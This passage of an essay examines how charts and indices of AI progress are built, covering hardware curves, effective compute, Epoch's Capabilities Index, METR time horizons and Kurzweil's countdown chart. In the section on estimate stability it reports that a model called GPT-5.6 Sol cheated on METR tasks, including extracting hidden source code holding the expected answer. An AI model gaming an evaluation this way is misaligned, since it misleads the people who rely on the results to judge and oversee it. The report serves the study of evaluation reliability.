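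Kurzweil's curve did less well, giving about 5 × 10^16 for 2025, roughly 900 times what the card can do. He assumed that machines after 2000 would use simpler, less precise calculations suited to neural networks, and Nvidia rates the card at up to 1.8 × 10^15 very imprecise 4-bit operations a second. Even on that count, the card falls short of the curve by a factor of nearly 30. Measured from the curve's value for 2000, the doubling time has been about 21 months on the ordinary count and 15 on the 4-bit count. The curve's doubling time in 2000 was between 14 and 15 months, so it has not shrunk on either count.

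Computers did not gain abilities in the order of the labels. A home computer with this card can run a language model that holds a conversation, translates and writes usable code, but no one can use the same card to make a robot as agile as a mouse. In *Singularity missed*, Piekniewski (2024) starts from the insect line and concludes that the forecast is already at least 23 years late. He also doubts that brains and computers belong on the same chart. According to a list in Computerwoche, Kurzweil predicted that computers would simulate an entire human brain by 2025, which has not happened either.

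Both men allowed for such failures. Kurzweil called the hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition" and said that the software mattered too. Moravec compared human abilities to a landscape that a flood is slowly covering, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess in the foothills, and movement and social interaction on the peaks. Conversation proved easier for machines than he thought, but they acquire abilities so unevenly that a landscape is still a better picture than a ladder. He also expected factories to train programs on far larger computers and copy the results into cheap machines, which is roughly what AI companies now do. But that makes $1,000 of computing the wrong quantity to plot, because what a model can do depends heavily on how much computing its developer could afford for training.

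### Aschenbrenner's school grades

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, plotted training computation instead and compared AI models with schoolchildren rather than animals. He measured progress in "effective compute", which is the amount of physical computing multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If a new method reaches the same test result as an old one with a tenth of the computing, a developer who uses it has ten times as much effective compute on the same machines. Aschenbrenner counted physical computing and algorithmic efficiency in orders of magnitude, or powers of ten, which can be added together. He estimated that each had been growing by about half an order of magnitude a year.

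| | GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Physical computing | 3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude | 2 to 3 |
| Algorithms | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3, best guess about 2 |
| Effective compute | 4.5 to 6 | 3 to 6, best guess about 5 |
| School label | preschooler to smart high-schooler | smart high-schooler to expert |

The best guess of 5 needs the higher figure for physical computing, which Aschenbrenner called plausible, whereas he thought the lower one very likely.

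Aschenbrenner's chart of effective compute leaves out a further kind of progress, which he calls "unhobbling". It means removing obvious handicaps from an existing model, for example by letting it work through a problem step by step or use a web browser. He thought these gains were about as large as the others but could not find a common unit for them. One of his examples comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. On its set of practical tasks, the same underlying GPT-4 went from 5 percent to nearly 40 percent as its tools and the training after its main run improved. A model's test score can therefore rise this much while its position on the chart hardly changes.

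The school labels rest mostly on impressions. GPT-2 could write a semi-coherent story but could barely count to five, which would be impressive in a preschooler. GPT-3 could follow simple instructions and do basic arithmetic, like a child at elementary school. GPT-4 had exam results, and it beat most high-schoolers on them. Aschenbrenner called comparisons with human intelligence "difficult and flawed" and admitted that GPT-4 was uneven, but the forecast depends on these comparisons. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* divides the forecast into two steps. The first is that effective compute will grow by another five orders of magnitude, and the second is that this growth will bring a comparable gain in ability. Input trends support the first step. The second assumes that the distance from smart high-schooler to expert is about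 the same as the distance from preschooler to smart high-schooler.

Nobody has measured that distance. School grades rank pupils, but they are not an interval scale like degrees Celsius, where each unit represents the same amount. A year of school at age five and a year of doctoral study take the same time, but it isn't clear what it would mean for them to add the same amount of intelligence. Estimates of the brain's computing speed don't help to place GPT-4 either. Its training took between 8 × 10^24 and 4 × 10^25 calculations. A brain would need 2,500 to 13,000 years to do that many at Moravec's rate, or 13 to 63 years at Kurzweil's.

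### The forecast for 2027, seen from late 2026

Aschenbrenner forecast that by 2027 models could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, and would look like remote colleagues instead of chatbots. He warned that the error bars were large and that a shortage of training data could stall progress.

The physical part has gone roughly as he expected. He projected that a hundredfold increase in computing power would require a cluster drawing about a gigawatt around 2026. In September 2026, the research institute Epoch AI put the largest operating AI data centre, Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts. He also expected the next generation or two of models to master GPQA, a set of science questions on which specialists with doctorates score about 80 percent. Six months after his forecast, OpenAI reported a score of 87.7 percent for its o3 model.

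The forecast about researchers is unresolved, but it looks much less strange than it did. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI claims to have an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028, three months after Aschenbrenner's period ends. Anthropic reported the same month that its Claude models led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Both companies were judging their own products, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

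Even if the forecast comes true on time, that won't confirm the chart's spacing, because much of the progress since 2024 came from teaching models to reason at length. Aschenbrenner foresaw this and counted it as unhobbling, which the chart leaves out. In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model up to then. OpenAI reported that it solved 37 percent of the problems from a competition mathematics exam, while o3-mini, a far cheaper model trained to reason, solved 87 percent.

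### The village idiot and Einstein

Some charts leave out the input and show only a scale of intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, drew the best-known one. In Read the Sequences' *My Childhood Role Model*, it is a horizontal line with a mouse, a chimpanzee, a village idiot and Einstein all near the left end, the last two almost touching. Nick Bostrom used the idea in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Urban (2015) popularized it in *The AI Revolution*, with a version that included a staircase. Mike Industries' *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2016) quotes a passage in which a machine two steps above us has as vast an advantage over us as we have over chimpanzees.

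People use these drawings to make two arguments. The first is that human intelligence is not a natural ceiling. *Plenty of room above us* points out that the speed of neurons and the width of the birth canal helped set our level, and neither limits a machine. This seems right, and it doesn't depend on how the names are spaced. The second argument, which depends entirely on the spacing, is that AI will pass through the human range so quickly that people will have little warning between a machine that is dull by human standards and one that outthinks everybody.

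Yudkowsky chose this spacing because Einstein and the village idiot have the same brain parts and differ only by minor genetic adjustments, while a chimpanzee's brain differs more in design. When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram in 2006, he said Einstein should be far off to the right. The line has no units, so no measurement could have settled the disagreement.

AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* accepts that human brains are nearly identical but denies that human intelligence must therefore span a narrow range. A slow car may be a fast car with a fault, and repairing the fault is far easier than designing the first working car. Similarly, people may differ in how well their brains carry out a shared design, and an engineer who has built a machine that matches the least able person may still be far from matching the most able.

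On tests that score both humans and machines, the time machines took to cross the human range has varied widely. In Moravec's chart of computer chess ratings, the climb took four decades, rising steadily from 800 in 1956, about the level of a small child, to over 2,700 in 1997, when Deep Blue beat Kasparov. Progress was much faster on the MATH benchmark, a set of high-school competition problems. A computer science doctoral student who did not especially like mathematics scored about 40 percent, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90. The best models reached 50 percent in mid-2022 and passed 90 within about two years. Yudkowsky's spacing fits the MATH results but not the chess ratings, so a single ladder for intelligence in general probably can't be right for both.

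### The case for labelled charts

A defender of these charts can accept most of the criticism and reply that the rough order has held. GPT-4 beats GPT-3, and GPT-3 beats GPT-2, on almost any test, and chess, speech recognition and machine vision all improved as programs got faster machines. Computing power is also easier to measure than ability. Records of computer prices go back more than a century, and researchers can estimate the training computation of a model such as GPT-4 to within a factor of about five. Tests of ability soon become too easy. Models had nearly solved MMLU, an exam-style test whose makers hoped it would last, after three years. Other measures, such as the length of task a model can complete, cover only a few years.

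People who trusted the input trends have also predicted AI progress better than many experts. In 1998, when many AI researchers thought human-like machines were centuries away, Moravec expected the hardware for them in the 2020s. When the MATH benchmark appeared in 2021, machine-learning researchers in a survey predicted little progress over the next few years, but the best score rose from about 5 percent to 50 percent within a year.

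This record is a good reason to expect more computing to produce more capable models, but a weaker reason to expect a gain of a particular size. Aschenbrenner remarks in a footnote that finding a consistent trend in test results is usually a matter of "finding the right log-log graph", one with logarithmic scales on both axes. He means this as reassurance, and it is evidence that progress is orderly. But if one has to choose the graph to get a straight line, the line can't also establish how much ability each step adds.

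Aschenbrenner projects that effective compute will grow roughly exponentially, by about one order of magnitude a year. If the school grades are evenly spaced along that curve, ability also rises steadily. With Yudkowsky's spacing, the same growth takes a model from village idiot to Einstein in a small fraction of the time it took to get from mouse to chimpanzee, while with Hofstadter's, going from village idiot to Einstein may take many more years. Aschenbrenner bases his prediction of a vertical takeoff on a separate argument, that automated researchers could compress a decade of algorithmic progress into one year.

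## Benchmark indices and task length as measures of AI capability

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with an agreed way of marking the answers, and a model's score is usually the percentage it gets right. Such scores measure ability more directly than computing power or school grades do. However, they don't show how much better one model is than another, which a forecaster needs to know to claim that progress is speeding up.

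### Floors, ceilings and a change of harness

Every benchmark is too hard for some models and too easy for others. GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is much better (Ho, Denain et al., *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, 2025). OpenAI's o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. Blind guessing earns 25 percent on questions with four options, so the floor can be above zero, and mistakes in the answer key can hold the ceiling below 100 percent. A benchmark separates models only between its floor and its ceiling, and models now cross that range quickly. A chart of one benchmark therefore tends to show a flat line, a steep climb and another flat line, even if the models improved steadily.

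ARC-AGI-3, a recent example, consists of small interactive games whose rules the player has to work out. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.5 percent. Claude Opus 5 reached 30 percent in July. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received two scores on the same day, 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent.

Both scores came from the same Astra model, run on two different harnesses. A harness is the software that presents problems to a model, passes on its answers and manages what it can still see of its earlier work. The foundation explains in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) that the lower score came from a standard harness that doesn't depend on which company made the model. The higher score came from a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing long sessions.

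Both scores are valid, and someone who wants to know what Astra can do with the best set-up may prefer 99.9 percent. But a chart that runs from 0.5 percent in March to 99.9 percent in September compares different set-ups, and 37 of its 99 points come from a change of software on a single day. The foundation treats 62.7 percent as the like-for-like figure. Even the rise to 62.7 percent is hard to interpret as an amount of progress, because the March models scored near zero, and a score that low doesn't show whether they were close to solving the games or far from it.

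### Stitching benchmarks into one index

Ho and colleagues get round the floors and ceilings by joining many benchmarks into one long scale. Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method is close to item response theory, which examiners use to estimate the ability of the candidates and the difficulty of the questions at the same time. Each model gets one number, its capability C. Each benchmark gets two, a difficulty D and a slope α. The predicted score is

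score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ is a sigmoid, so the predicted score is 50 percent when capability equals difficulty. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73 percent, one two units above scores 88 percent, and one a unit below scores 27 percent. With a steeper slope, the score rises from near zero to near 100 percent over a narrower range of capability.

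Suppose three models, released a year apart, take an easy test and a hard one. The easy test has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Model A scores 50 percent on it, so its capability is 0, and model B scores 88 percent, so its capability is 2. On the hard test, B scores 27 percent and model C scores 73 percent. B's scores on the two tests put A and C on the same scale, even though neither test measures both of them well. How far C is above B depends on the slope of the hard test.

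| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Capability if the hard test's slope is 1 | Capability if it is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 5% or 1% | 0 | 0 |
| B | 88% | 27% | 2 | 2 |
| C | 98% or 95% | 73% | 4 | 3 |

If the slope is 1, the models improve by two units every year, but if it is 2, progress halves in the second year. The scores in the middle of the range are the same in both cases, so the statistician has to choose the slope from the extreme scores, which guessing, faulty questions and luck distort the most. The choice depends on whether A gets 5 or 1 percent on the hard test and whether C gets 98 or 95 percent on the easy one.

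In practice, scores from many models and benchmarks help determine each slope. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairings, and excluded models with three or fewer scores. They estimated all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by minimizing the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on large values. The calculation does not use release dates, yet the capabilities of the best models fall roughly along a straight line when plotted against time.

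The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty changes no prediction, and neither does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. Epoch AI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which puts GPT-4 at about 126. GPT-5 is 66 percent above GPT-4 on the first scale and 19 percent above it on the second, so neither percentage is meaningful. But if one gap between models is twice as large as another in the original units, it should also be twice as large in Epoch's, just as with temperature differences in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

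Equal gaps in the ECI correspond to unequal gaps in a benchmark score. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-5 nano had an ECI of 138.8 and solved 8 percent of a set of FrontierMath problems, while GPT-5 mini had an ECI of 142.0 and solved 19 percent. On a sigmoid through those two points, three more increases of 3.2 ECI points would raise the score to 39, 63 and then 82 percent. Two points are too few to determine the real curve, but this example shows how a benchmark score can seem to take off and then stall while the ECI rises at a constant rate.

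By the same arithmetic, on a benchmark with a slope of 1, the six-month rise on ARC-AGI-3 from 0.5 to 62.7 percent would be worth 5.8 units of capability, and the same-day jump from 62.7 to 99.9 percent after a change of harness would be worth 6.4. Oddly, the change of harness would then count for more than six months of progress, even though it added fewer percentage points. The fitting procedure reduces this effect because it minimises errors in the scores themselves, and 98 and 99.9 percent are almost the same score. Astra's position on the capability scale would then depend largely on other benchmarks.

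A single number also leaves out differences between models. Claude models do better than the formula predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI found that two numbers account for most of the variation in benchmark scores. One is roughly the general capability that the ECI measures. He named the other "Claudiness", meaning strength at coding and weakness at vision and mathematics. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the one-number formula still accounts for about 81 percent of the variation on average.

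### Measuring tasks in human time

Nobody knows what an ECI of 150 would allow a model to do. METR wanted a unit that people already understand, so Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed measuring tasks by how long they take a person, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50 percent chance of completing. It isn't the time the model takes, which is usually several times shorter, or the time it can work without supervision.

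METR's current set has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person seconds and the longest about 30 hours. METR measures these times by paying skilled professionals to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that a task typically gets about four attempts. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so one hour and four hours average to two hours. For 29 percent of the tasks, METR has no valid measurement, often because too few people succeeded, and uses an expert's estimate instead.

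METR then runs a model on each task several times and fits the curve

P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t)),

where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's time horizon and β says how fast success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the logarithms cancel and the chance of success is 50 percent. Suppose a model has a horizon of 60 minutes and β is 0.6, with logarithms to base 2. It should succeed at 65 percent of half-hour tasks and 35 percent of two-hour tasks. Its 80 percent horizon, the length of task it completes four times out of five, is only 12 minutes.

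This is nearly the ECI's formula, with log h in place of capability and log t in place of difficulty. The important difference is that METR measures difficulty by timing people on the tasks, while Epoch AI infers it from models' scores.

Tasks near a model's 50 percent time horizon can differ widely in how reliably the model completes them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times also depend on who does the task. METR compares its contractors to new hires who have never seen the project, and its own engineers were about ten times faster on tasks taken from METR's own code.

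### How much the estimates move

METR reported in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) that only 31 of its 228 tasks take people eight hours or more. It warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current task set. METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker on 8 May 2026 and estimated its time horizon at at least 16 hours. The model was still the tracker's latest entry at the start of September.

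The estimate for a strong model also depends on its results on easy tasks, because one curve has to fit the results on both easy and hard tasks. Changing Claude Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to successes lowers its horizon by about 25 percent. The extra successes make the fitted curve steeper, so it crosses 50 percent at a shorter task length. A measure of ability should not fall when a model succeeds at more tasks.

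METR has revised its time horizon estimates twice in 2026. In January it enlarged its set of tasks, and GPT-5's horizon rose from 137 minutes to 214. On 3 March it corrected a mistake in regularization, the penalty that keeps a fitted curve's coefficients small. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026), the correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent. Claude Opus 4.5's, for example, fell from 320 minutes in January to 293. These changes are small compared with the growth since 2023, but large enough to affect comparisons between neighbouring models.

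Cheating is a bigger problem. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic harness. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR could treat such attempts in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
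| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which explains the very wide interval in the middle row. The first and last values differ by more than four doublings. On a chart of horizons, the last value would make the line nearly vertical, while the first would place Sol slightly below Opus 4.6. METR judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models.

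### The same progress in minutes and in points

GPT-4, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 have both an ECI and a time horizon, so the two measures can be compared directly. Their time horizons were 3.5, 214 and about 719 minutes, respectively.

| | GPT-4 to GPT-5 | GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | 24 points | under 6 points |
| Time horizon, in minutes added | 210 | 505 |
| Time horizon, in doublings | 5.9 | 1.7 |

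The time horizon rose by more than twice as many minutes from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 as it had from GPT-4 to GPT-5, while the ECI score rose by less than a quarter as many points. GPT-5 came 29 months after GPT-4, and Opus 4.6 only six months after GPT-5. The horizon therefore grew by about 7 minutes a month in the earlier period and 84 in the later one, more than eleven times as fast. The ECI's monthly gain rose by a fifth at most.

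METR's correction doesn't explain this. The comparison is slightly uneven because the value for Opus 4.6 dates from after the correction and the other two from before it. If GPT-5's horizon fell by the full 20 percent, to 171 minutes, Opus 4.6's gain would be 548 minutes, or 2.1 doublings. Noise in the ECI doesn't explain it either. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for o3, for example, is about three points wide.

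The last row of the table resolves most of the conflict. Counted in doublings, GPT-5's gain was about 3.4 times that of Opus 4.6, close to the ratio in ECI points. Ho and colleagues found the same relation across many models. A straight line from capability to the logarithm of the horizon accounted for 85 percent of the variation, and their formula is

h = e^(3.69C − 4.58),

with h in minutes. It gives 3.8 minutes for GPT-4 and 181 for GPT-5. An increase of one unit in C multiplies the horizon by 40, so if C rises at a constant rate, h has to grow exponentially. Most of the contrast between a calm ECI chart and an alarming chart of minutes therefore comes from the choice of vertical scale. Calling progress steady or explosive requires a reason to prefer one of the scales.

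### Lewis's argument that no scale is right

Gregory Lewis, then a contractor for the research organisation Forethought, doubts that there is such a reason. He set out his argument in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (Lewis, 2026).

Claims that AI progress is accelerating require an interval scale, because saying that AI improved more this year than last year means comparing two differences. School grades don't form an interval scale. Saying that one model is "twice as capable" as another requires a ratio scale, which is an interval scale with a true zero. A ranking of models from worst to best is not enough to support either claim.

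A test score is different from the trait behind it, and both are different from the thing people care about. If one person gets six out of ten on a mathematics test and another gets four, the first is probably better at mathematics, even if the test is a fairly loose guide. But it would be absurd to conclude that the first is 50 percent better. A score loosely connected to an ability usually still ranks people correctly, but it measures the size of the gap between them only if the connection is almost exact. A runner's time over 100 metres has such a connection to speed, because running that distance quickly is nearly the same thing as being fast. Sprint times also tell a football scout something about a player, but nobody would use them to measure footballing ability.

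Lewis argues that the ECI's units come from the sigmoid, which treats a rise from 50 to 73 percent as equal to a rise from 73 to 88. A straight line cut off at 0 and 100 fits the benchmark scores almost as well, but would make the later rise about a third smaller. Lewis considers this a minor problem, since the chart would look much the same overall. He is more worried by the assumption that every benchmark has a curve of the same shape, stretched or shifted. He sees no reason why tests of chess puzzles, science questions and coding should all share one. People also design new benchmarks to separate the models of the day, so the tests change along with the models. Without a common shape, the scores can only be used to rank the models.

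Time horizons have a real unit and a real zero, but Lewis thinks their exponential growth may come from how the time people need increases with difficulty. A somewhat harder task multiplies the time a person needs rather than adding a fixed number of minutes. Someone who can answer a times-table question in a second might need weeks with the textbooks to answer one from a doctoral exam. Research on how long people take to answer test questions supports this, since the times typically spread out evenly on a logarithmic scale. If each equal step in difficulty multiplies the human time by the same factor, a model that improves by equal steps will have an exponentially growing horizon. In METR's data, each additional 6 percent of tasks solved goes with roughly one doubling of the horizon.

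He also tests the alternative, that capability rises in proportion to minutes. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 one of 719, so the improvement of 426 minutes would be larger than all the progress from the beginning of computing to Opus 4.5. Few people would describe a version update that way. Any exponential has this consequence, because its last doubling makes up half of the total.

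Lewis concludes that current measures determine capability only up to an order-preserving transformation, so anyone can stretch or squeeze parts of the scale as long as the models stay in the same order. This is a serious problem for takeoff charts. The best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. The table illustrates the problem by continuing that rate from a score of 150 and relabeling the same scores in two ways.

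| Year | ECI | 1,000/(200 − ECI) | √(ECI − 150) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 20 | 0 |
| 1 | 164 | 28 | 3.7 |
| 2 | 178 | 45 | 5.3 |
| 3 | 192 | 125 | 6.5 |

All three columns rank the models in the same order. The ECI rises steadily, the last column rises more and more slowly, and the third becomes infinite after about three years and seven months. Each relabelled scale fits the benchmark scores exactly as well as the ECI does if the sigmoid's shape is adjusted to match. Nobody proposes the third column as a measure of intelligence, but because it fits equally well, a vertical asymptote in a capability index proves little without an independent argument for the index's units.

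However, a sharp kink in a trend survives any smooth transformation of the scale, while a gradual bend may not. If C is the original scale and f the transformation, the new slope is f′(C) times the old one. When a trend suddenly becomes twice as steep, f′(C) is the same just before and just after, so the transformed trend also becomes twice as steep. Lewis therefore needs a separate argument, about a change in the tests, to question the apparent speedup of 2024.

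### In defence of minutes and points

The best defence of METR's horizon is that it doesn't have to be treated as a measure of intelligence. Employers pay for labour by the hour, so it matters in itself whether a machine can complete a task that takes a person a day or a month. The claim that the horizon has doubled is about task length, and it would remain true even if "capability" turned out to have no exact meaning. I think this defence succeeds, but only for claims about tasks. It doesn't justify inferring from a doubled horizon that intelligence has doubled.

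A time horizon can be a meaningful measure but a poor guide to economic effects, because METR's tasks differ from ordinary work. METR says that an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI can automate jobs, because its tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, whereas most jobs involve other people and unclear goals. In its original study, AI models did worse on messier tasks. Lewis adds that as horizons rose from about one hour to about five in 2025 and 2026, METR's estimates of the effect on programmers' productivity went from a 20 percent loss to a 20 percent gain, with many caveats about the gain.

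Lewis also objects that a "two-hour task" might take one hour or four if METR hired different people. But he says this would multiply all the times by roughly the same factor. On a logarithmic chart, the whole line would shift up or down and its slope would hardly change, so the objection weakens the claim that a model has a two-hour horizon more than the claim that horizons are doubling.

Epoch AI defends the ECI's units more directly. It describes the scale as linear, so a gain from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as a gain from 140 to 150. It doesn't claim that anything else is linear in ECI points, and gives METR's horizon as a counterexample. When Epoch launched the index, the horizon doubled with roughly every 5-point gain. To compare the two measures, Epoch takes the logarithm of the horizon, which puts it on an "approximately linear scale". Epoch therefore agrees with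 Lewis that minutes are the wrong unit for comparing gains in ability.

Users' impressions of the models give the scale weaker support. Ho and colleagues estimated that the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 was perhaps twice the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4, but many users had found GPT-4 the bigger advance. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the change less noticeable, or that sparse data made the estimates for older models unreliable. Either may be true, but if users' impressions are dismissed when they conflict with the scale, they can't be used to support it. The remaining reasons to accept the scale are that its logistic formula is simple and predicts scores fairly well.

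Lewis accepts that some comparisons go beyond rankings, because people can sometimes compare gaps without having a unit. The United States is less democratic than Iceland and more democratic than North Korea, and almost everyone would agree that the gap to North Korea is larger. He likewise grants that capability is closer to being linear in the ECI than in the ECI raised to the 250th power. He also compares measuring AI capability to the early history of the thermometer. Mercury and alcohol expand at slightly different rates, so thermometers made with them gave different readings between their fixed points until physicists developed a theory of heat that supplied a proper scale. AI has no such theory yet, and its measures differ far more than the thermometers' readings did.

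I would therefore use ECI points or doublings of the time horizon to compare how much models have improved, and treat a moderate bend in either as weak evidence. Minutes are the right unit for estimating when a machine could take over a task of a given length.

### Equal multiples are not equal steps

Lewis's objection concerns what the whole scale means. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, used METR's own data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models to look for unevenness within the scale. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this straight line with a spline, a curve that can bend to fit the data, and used the same curve for all the models. They also let each task be harder or easier than its length suggests and allowed for similarities between related tasks.

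The fitted curve is close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI models than shorter ones. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same height on METR's logarithmic chart.

Nguyen and Fithian checked that the bend was more than an accident of the data by dividing the tasks into five groups, fitting the curves to four and predicting the results on the fifth, with each group left out in turn. Their estimates beat a strong version of METR's method on all twelve measures of accuracy. Most of the gain came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, as expected if the flat stretch is real. The new horizon falls outside METR's 95 percent interval for some of those models. The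 two methods give almost the same success curves for the strongest models.

Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, as a number that determines its chances of success on all the tasks, without converting it into minutes. Once rescaled, these abilities matched the logarithms of METR's horizons almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons did. This supports the comparison between GPT-4 and its successors, even though GPT-4's horizon of 3.5 minutes lies inside the flat stretch.

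They explain that METR's straight line is wrong in one stretch, but that this has little effect on a model's estimated ability, which depends on its results on every task. METR's chart is thus a good chart of ability on METR's tasks, even where its labels in minutes are doubtful, and the ratio of 3.4 between GPT-5's gain and that of Opus 4.6 can be used to compare such abilities. This doesn't answer Lewis, because the unit of ability still comes from a logistic curve. Nguyen and Fithian also assume that the tasks are representative and that human time means the same thing for every task.

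Their result matters most for extrapolating METR's chart beyond its longest tasks, which take about 30 hours. Difficulty may not keep rising in a straight line past that point. If the difficulty curve flattened again between, for example, a week and a month, a small gain in ability would carry a model's horizon from a week to a month. METR's chart would then rise sharply even though the model had improved no faster than before. If the curve became steep there instead, horizons would seem to stall while ability kept rising.

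## How the choice of time axis shapes the curve

Nearly every takeoff chart has time along the bottom. Whoever draws the chart has to decide whether to count years forward on a calendar or back from the present, when to start the series, and whether to date an AI model by when its developer finished it or when customers could use it. Some charts plot progress against computing power instead of years. These choices can change how steep a trend looks, and counting back from the present can make events seem to speed up as they approach today even if they didn't.

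### Kurzweil's countdown

Kurzweil's chart "Countdown to Singularity", on page 17 of *The Singularity Is Near*, plots milestones of biological and technological evolution from the first life to the computer. According to *Chart Countdown to Singularity*, a page of notes on the book's website, the horizontal axis is "Time before Present (Years)" and the vertical axis is "Time to Next Event (Years)". Both axes are logarithmic. The points fall near a straight line that slopes down from the top left, where the gaps between milestones are billions of years, to the bottom right, where they are decades. On page 18, Kurzweil plotted the same events on a linear time axis, and almost all of them pile up against the right-hand edge.

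The notes cite research papers and reference works for the dates, but they give no rule for choosing the events. Kurzweil (2006) recounts that some people said he had included only points that fitted the line. He answered with fourteen lists by other people, most of whom had not been writing about acceleration. The sources included Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, the American Museum of Natural History and the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. The lists gave different dates for some events, such as the beginning of agriculture, but together they still made a fairly straight line.

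The physicist Theodore Modis had collected these lists for his own research and grouped their 302 events into 28 "canonical milestones" from the Big Bang to the Internet. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) acknowledges that only twelve of his fifteen lists were independent. One came without dates, so he supplied them himself, and another consisted of his own guesses. One source was an assignment that a biology professor had posted for a class. Sagan's was the only dated list that covered the whole period.

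### How a list can count down to the present

Suppose someone lists one event from a billion years ago, one from a hundred million years ago, one from ten million years ago, and so on.

| Years before the present | Years to the next event |
|---|---|
| 1,000,000,000 | 900,000,000 |
| 100,000,000 | 90,000,000 |
| 10,000,000 | 9,000,000 |
| … | … |
| 1,000 | 900 |
| 100 | 90 |
| 10 | 9 |

The gap is 90 percent of the event's age in every row. More generally, if each event is r times as old as the next, an event of age T has a gap of T − T/r, or T(1 − 1/r), after it. Taking logarithms gives

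log(gap) = log T + log(1 − 1/r),

which is a straight line with a slope of 1 on Kurzweil's axes. The gap shrinks to nothing only when T is zero, and T is zero at the present. The blog post *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006) published this derivation a few months after Kurzweil's book came out. It uses no fact about history except that the list maker spaced the events evenly on a logarithmic scale of age.

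Someone compiling a list the same way in another century would have produced the same chart with a different end date. The next table gives the years that fall at the same marks on the time axis for lists compiled in 1500, 1900 and 2000.

| Age of the event | List made in 1500 | List made in 1900 | List made in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 years | about 8500 BCE | about 8100 BCE | about 8000 BCE |
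| 1,000 years | 500 | 900 | 1000 |
| 100 years | 1400 | 1800 | 1900 |
| 10 years | 1490 | 1890 | 1990 |
| 1 year | 1499 | 1899 | 1999 |

The three lists give identical points on Kurzweil's axes because the horizontal axis shows ages instead of dates. The person in 1500 and the person in 1900 would each see history counting down to their own year.

Modis's milestones come close to this pattern. Excluding the last step, each milestone is on average about 2.1 times as old as the next, and the ratio always lies between about 1.5 and 4. His method probably contributed to this, because he sorted the events into time intervals that widen with age. For example, his milestone at 430 million years ago combines the Cambrian explosion, when most animal body plans appeared, with the first land plants, trees, insects and reptiles, which together span some 200 million years. But the transistor and the Internet,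 only 45 years apart, count as separate milestones.

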